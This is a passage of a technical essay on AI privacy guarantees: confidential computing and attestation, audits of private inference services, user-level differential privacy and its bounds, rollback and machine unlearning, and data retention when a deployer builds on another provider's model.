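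Confidential computing now slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a large Qwen model on the company's Blackwell Ultra processors. Turning on confidential computing reduced output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. Even the largest of these losses is small compared with the output lost when a machine sits idle. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 combinations it tested. These are a vendor's measurements of its own product.

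Attestation identifies the software without showing that it is correct. If Cloudflare had run the same faulty version of SGLang in a trusted execution environment, the hardware would have attested that version accurately, and the server would still have put some users' text in other users' answers. Confidential computing protects Ana from the operator, but it protects her from Ben only if the attested software keeps their data separate.

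But attestation lets customers check promises they would otherwise have to take on trust. If a deployer publishes code that writes no logs and gives each user a separate cache, and the fingerprint matches that code, the customer has evidence of those protections that a contract could not provide. Apple follows this approach with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its devices. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and the company publishes all of that software in compiled form for researchers to inspect. When Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in 2026, it phased in the full protections over the summer, so for a time users could not tell from the name alone what protection they had.

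A laboratory with a secret model has a harder problem. In a joint paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate parts of confidential inference. A laboratory can attest a fingerprint of its software without publishing the code, but outsiders then learn only that the software hasn't changed. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source alternative that runs on hardware anyone can buy and keeps a tamper-proof record of the software it runs.

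Audits have found large gaps between what providers advertise and what users can check. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that RedPill, which sells private access to AI models, ran some of them on development versions of its system software. The attested startup script let the operator log in to the machine, so the attestation could be accurate even though the server had a back door. For other models RedPill offered, there was too little evidence to establish which code was running.

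The connection to the server can also fail to hide who sent a request. Apple tries to prevent this by passing requests through relays run by two other companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if those companies colluded with Apple, they could identify someone and direct that person's requests to a compromised machine. The article also reports that the security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's private AI system and found that a malicious server could identify users by giving each one a different encryption key.

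Updates are another difficulty. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists them among the open challenges in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Each new version has a new fingerprint that somebody must check. If the attestation also covered the weights, a model like Composer, which gets a new checkpoint every five hours, would need almost five checks a day.

### User-level differential privacy

All of these promises concern how a service stores and processes data. A deployer that does want to train on its users can promise something about the result. *User-level differential privacy* limits how much the trained model can depend on any one person. For every pair of training sets D and D′ that differ in one user's data, it requires

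Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, which includes random choices, so the same data can produce different models. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that recommend Ana's restaurant. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) allows a small exception to that limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that δ is usually much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

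If ε is 1 and δ is 0, Ana's data can make any outcome at most e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. If the model would recommend her restaurant with a probability of 1 in 1,000 without her data, the probability with it is at most about 2.7 in 1,000. The same bound limits both how much Ana can change the model that Ben gets and how much Ben can learn from the model about whether her data was in the training set.

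The bound weakens quickly if Ana has several accounts. Each account multiplies it by e^ε, so the bound for k accounts is e^(kε).

| Accounts acting together | Largest increase in an outcome's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 7.4 times |
| 5 | 148 times |
| 10 | about 22,000 times |

With ten accounts, the 1-in-1,000 outcome could become almost certain without breaking the guarantee, so the guarantee provides no useful limit in that case. The actual effect might be far smaller, because the bound describes the worst case. But to promise a factor of 2.7 against ten accounts, a deployer would have to set ε to 0.1, which takes roughly ten times as much noise.

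The noise goes into each training update. In simplified form,

update = (1/N) × [ Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + Z ]

where gᵢ is the push on the weights from user i's data, N is the number of users and Z is random noise. The minimum shortens any push longer than C, which caps each person's contribution. The noise is large enough, relative to C, to hide whether any one person contributed at all.

*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi et al., 2025) explains that both steps make the model less accurate and increase the data it needs to learn the same thing. The effect is greatest in large models, because the noise reaches every weight while the cap on the useful signal stays the same. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as still substantial, even with methods that train only a small set of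 extra weights. Having more users helps, because dividing by a larger N shrinks the noise but not the preferences that people share.

Repeated training weakens the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate updates add up. If each of Composer's updates had an ε of 0.1, somebody who contributed to 100 updates would have a total ε of 10, and the limit would be 22,000 again. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but a continuously updated model still needs far more noise than one trained once.

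A deployer can also make ε look better by protecting something smaller than a person. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts. If Ana has sent 1,000 prompts and each has an ε of 1, the simple bound for all her data is a factor of e^1,000. VaultGemma, an open one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in 2025, has the same problem. Its ε of at most 2 applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. Google likened its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

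Google uses user-level differential privacy for the small models that predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard. Its published figures correspond to an ε between roughly 4 and 16 at a δ of one in ten billion. This task is much easier than a chatbot's, and Gboard can spread the noise over an enormous number of users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current data policies don't offer this guarantee for training on people's chats.

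At an ε of 10 or more, the formula allows so much leakage that any protection depends on real attackers falling short of the worst case. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) tested how much protection language models get in practice, which was still unclear. Customers can't measure ε by talking to a model. They would need the training code and records, or an attestation that the training program ran as published.

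### Undoing the damage

If a bad update has reached users, the deployer can restore an older checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A rollback removes everything the newer version learned, good or bad, and works only if the deployer has kept a checkpoint from before the problem began. Someone who had been nudging a model for six months would probably have affected all the recent checkpoints. Restoring the weights also doesn't correct the notes, cached answers and finished work that the faulty version produced.

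Stored data is easier to remove if the deployer knows where all the copies are. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, quotes OpenAI's instructions for removing a fact completely. The user has to delete it from past chats, archived chats, files and the memory summary, and disconnect any app that contains it. If Ana deletes only the summary and later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may rebuild the summary from the chats she kept.

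OpenAI says it may keep logs of a saved memory for 30 days after the user deletes it. A memory that Ana forgets to delete can last much longer, though the article's headline suggests that a memory can survive for 30 days after the chat.

Removing text from a trained model is harder still. Deleting Ana's chat from the training data leaves the weights as they were. Researchers call the removal of its effects *machine unlearning*. The ideal result would be a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without her:

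U(M(D), Ana) ≈ M(D − Ana)

where U is the unlearning procedure and D − Ana is the training data without hers. Training again from the beginning achieves this by definition, but no company would retrain a leading model each time somebody deleted an account. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights to make the unwanted text less likely.

It is hard to prove that such an adjustment worked. A tester can ask the model for Ana's address in a thousand ways and get nothing, but the next wording might produce it. Searching for exact matches would also miss altered copies, as Barbero and colleagues found. And if the model does produce the address, it may have learned it from a public web page. The clean test is to compare the model with one retrained without Ana's data, but a company that could afford the retraining could simply use the retrained model instead.

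The problem is worse when her data has also influenced other models. Her ratings may have shaped a reward model that scores next year's chatbot, and a smaller model may have learned from the original model's answers. Differential privacy avoids much of the problem by setting a limit on her effect before training begins. With a small user-level ε, the model is already close to one trained without her data.

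### Building on another company's model

Many deployers don't own the model they offer. Suppose that a start-up sells an assistant for lawyers, built on Claude Fable 5.2. The start-up can delete everything on its own servers at once, but that doesn't delete what others hold. The text survives for

max(start-up's retention, gateway's retention, model provider's retention)

which is at least 30 days under Anthropic's standard terms. In Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company states that the rule applies wherever it offers these models, including other companies' clouds. Certain products built on Claude may offer zero retention to their own eligible business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic, which can change or withdraw the arrangement. A start-up without such an agreement can't honestly promise a law firm that nobody will store its drafts, unless it uses a different model.

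Which company holds the data also depends on the route, though the lawyers see the same assistant in every case. If the start-up reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and the retained text stays in Amazon's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. On Google Cloud, the processor is either Google or Anthropic, depending on which of the two versions of the service the start-up uses.

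The provider's other promises often cover only the start-up. A provider that keeps its customers' caches apart treats the start-up as one customer, so the start-up has to separate the law firms itself. OpenAI promises written notice before it makes a model ineligible for zero retention, but it notifies only its own customer, who must then warn everyone else. The start-up can't restore an old checkpoint that the provider has retired, and it doesn't know whose ratings went into the current one.

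A deployer could run an open model instead. It would then control the logs, caches, batches and updates, and could put the whole system in a trusted execution environment. It still wouldn't know everything the developer had trained the model on, and the best open models are some months behind the leading ones.

### Which promises cover which channels

The table shows what each promise does on its own if the deployer keeps it. It covers effects between a customer and strangers, not between colleagues. "Closed" means nothing passes in either direction, and "reduced" means the effect passes in only one direction or is smaller or rarer.

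| Channel | No training on the customer's data | Zero retention | Separate stores and caches | Dedicated hardware | Confidential computing | User-level differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Conversation text | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Continuous updates | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Open | Reduced |
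| Personalisation | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open | Open | Reduced |
| Shared memory | Open | Reduced | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
| Prompt caches | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Batches | Open | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
| Serving faults | Open | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open |

Confidential computing has little effect in this table because it mainly protects customers from the operator. It is useful here because it lets customers verify the claims in the other columns. Batch-invariant computation, which isn't in the table, would avoid the cost of a separate machine and still keep other people's requests from changing the words of an answer.

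No promise closes any of the first four channels, because the customer's model has still learned from other people. A deployer could close the first three by never training on its users at all. It can't keep learning from them and also offer noninterference to each one. Consider the model that a newcomer receives. If Ana's data must not affect it, then removing her data leaves the model the same. Removing Ben's data from what remains can't change it either, and so on through the whole list of users:

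M(D) = M(D − Ana) = M(D − Ana − Ben) = … = M(no users)

Under complete noninterference in training, a new user gets exactly the model that the deployer would have built if nobody had ever used the service. A deployer can offer noninterference to some customers, as it does when it excludes business data from training, but it then has to learn from the rest.

Differential privacy with ε and δ both at zero leads to the same result. With an ε of 0.01, one person can raise the probability of an outcome by only about 1%, while 1,000 people together can raise it by a factor of up to 22,000. The model can therefore learn what many users have in common while depending very little on any one of them. But the bound is the same for 1,000 people who share a preference as for one person with 1,000 accounts, so the deployer has to tell them apart by other means.
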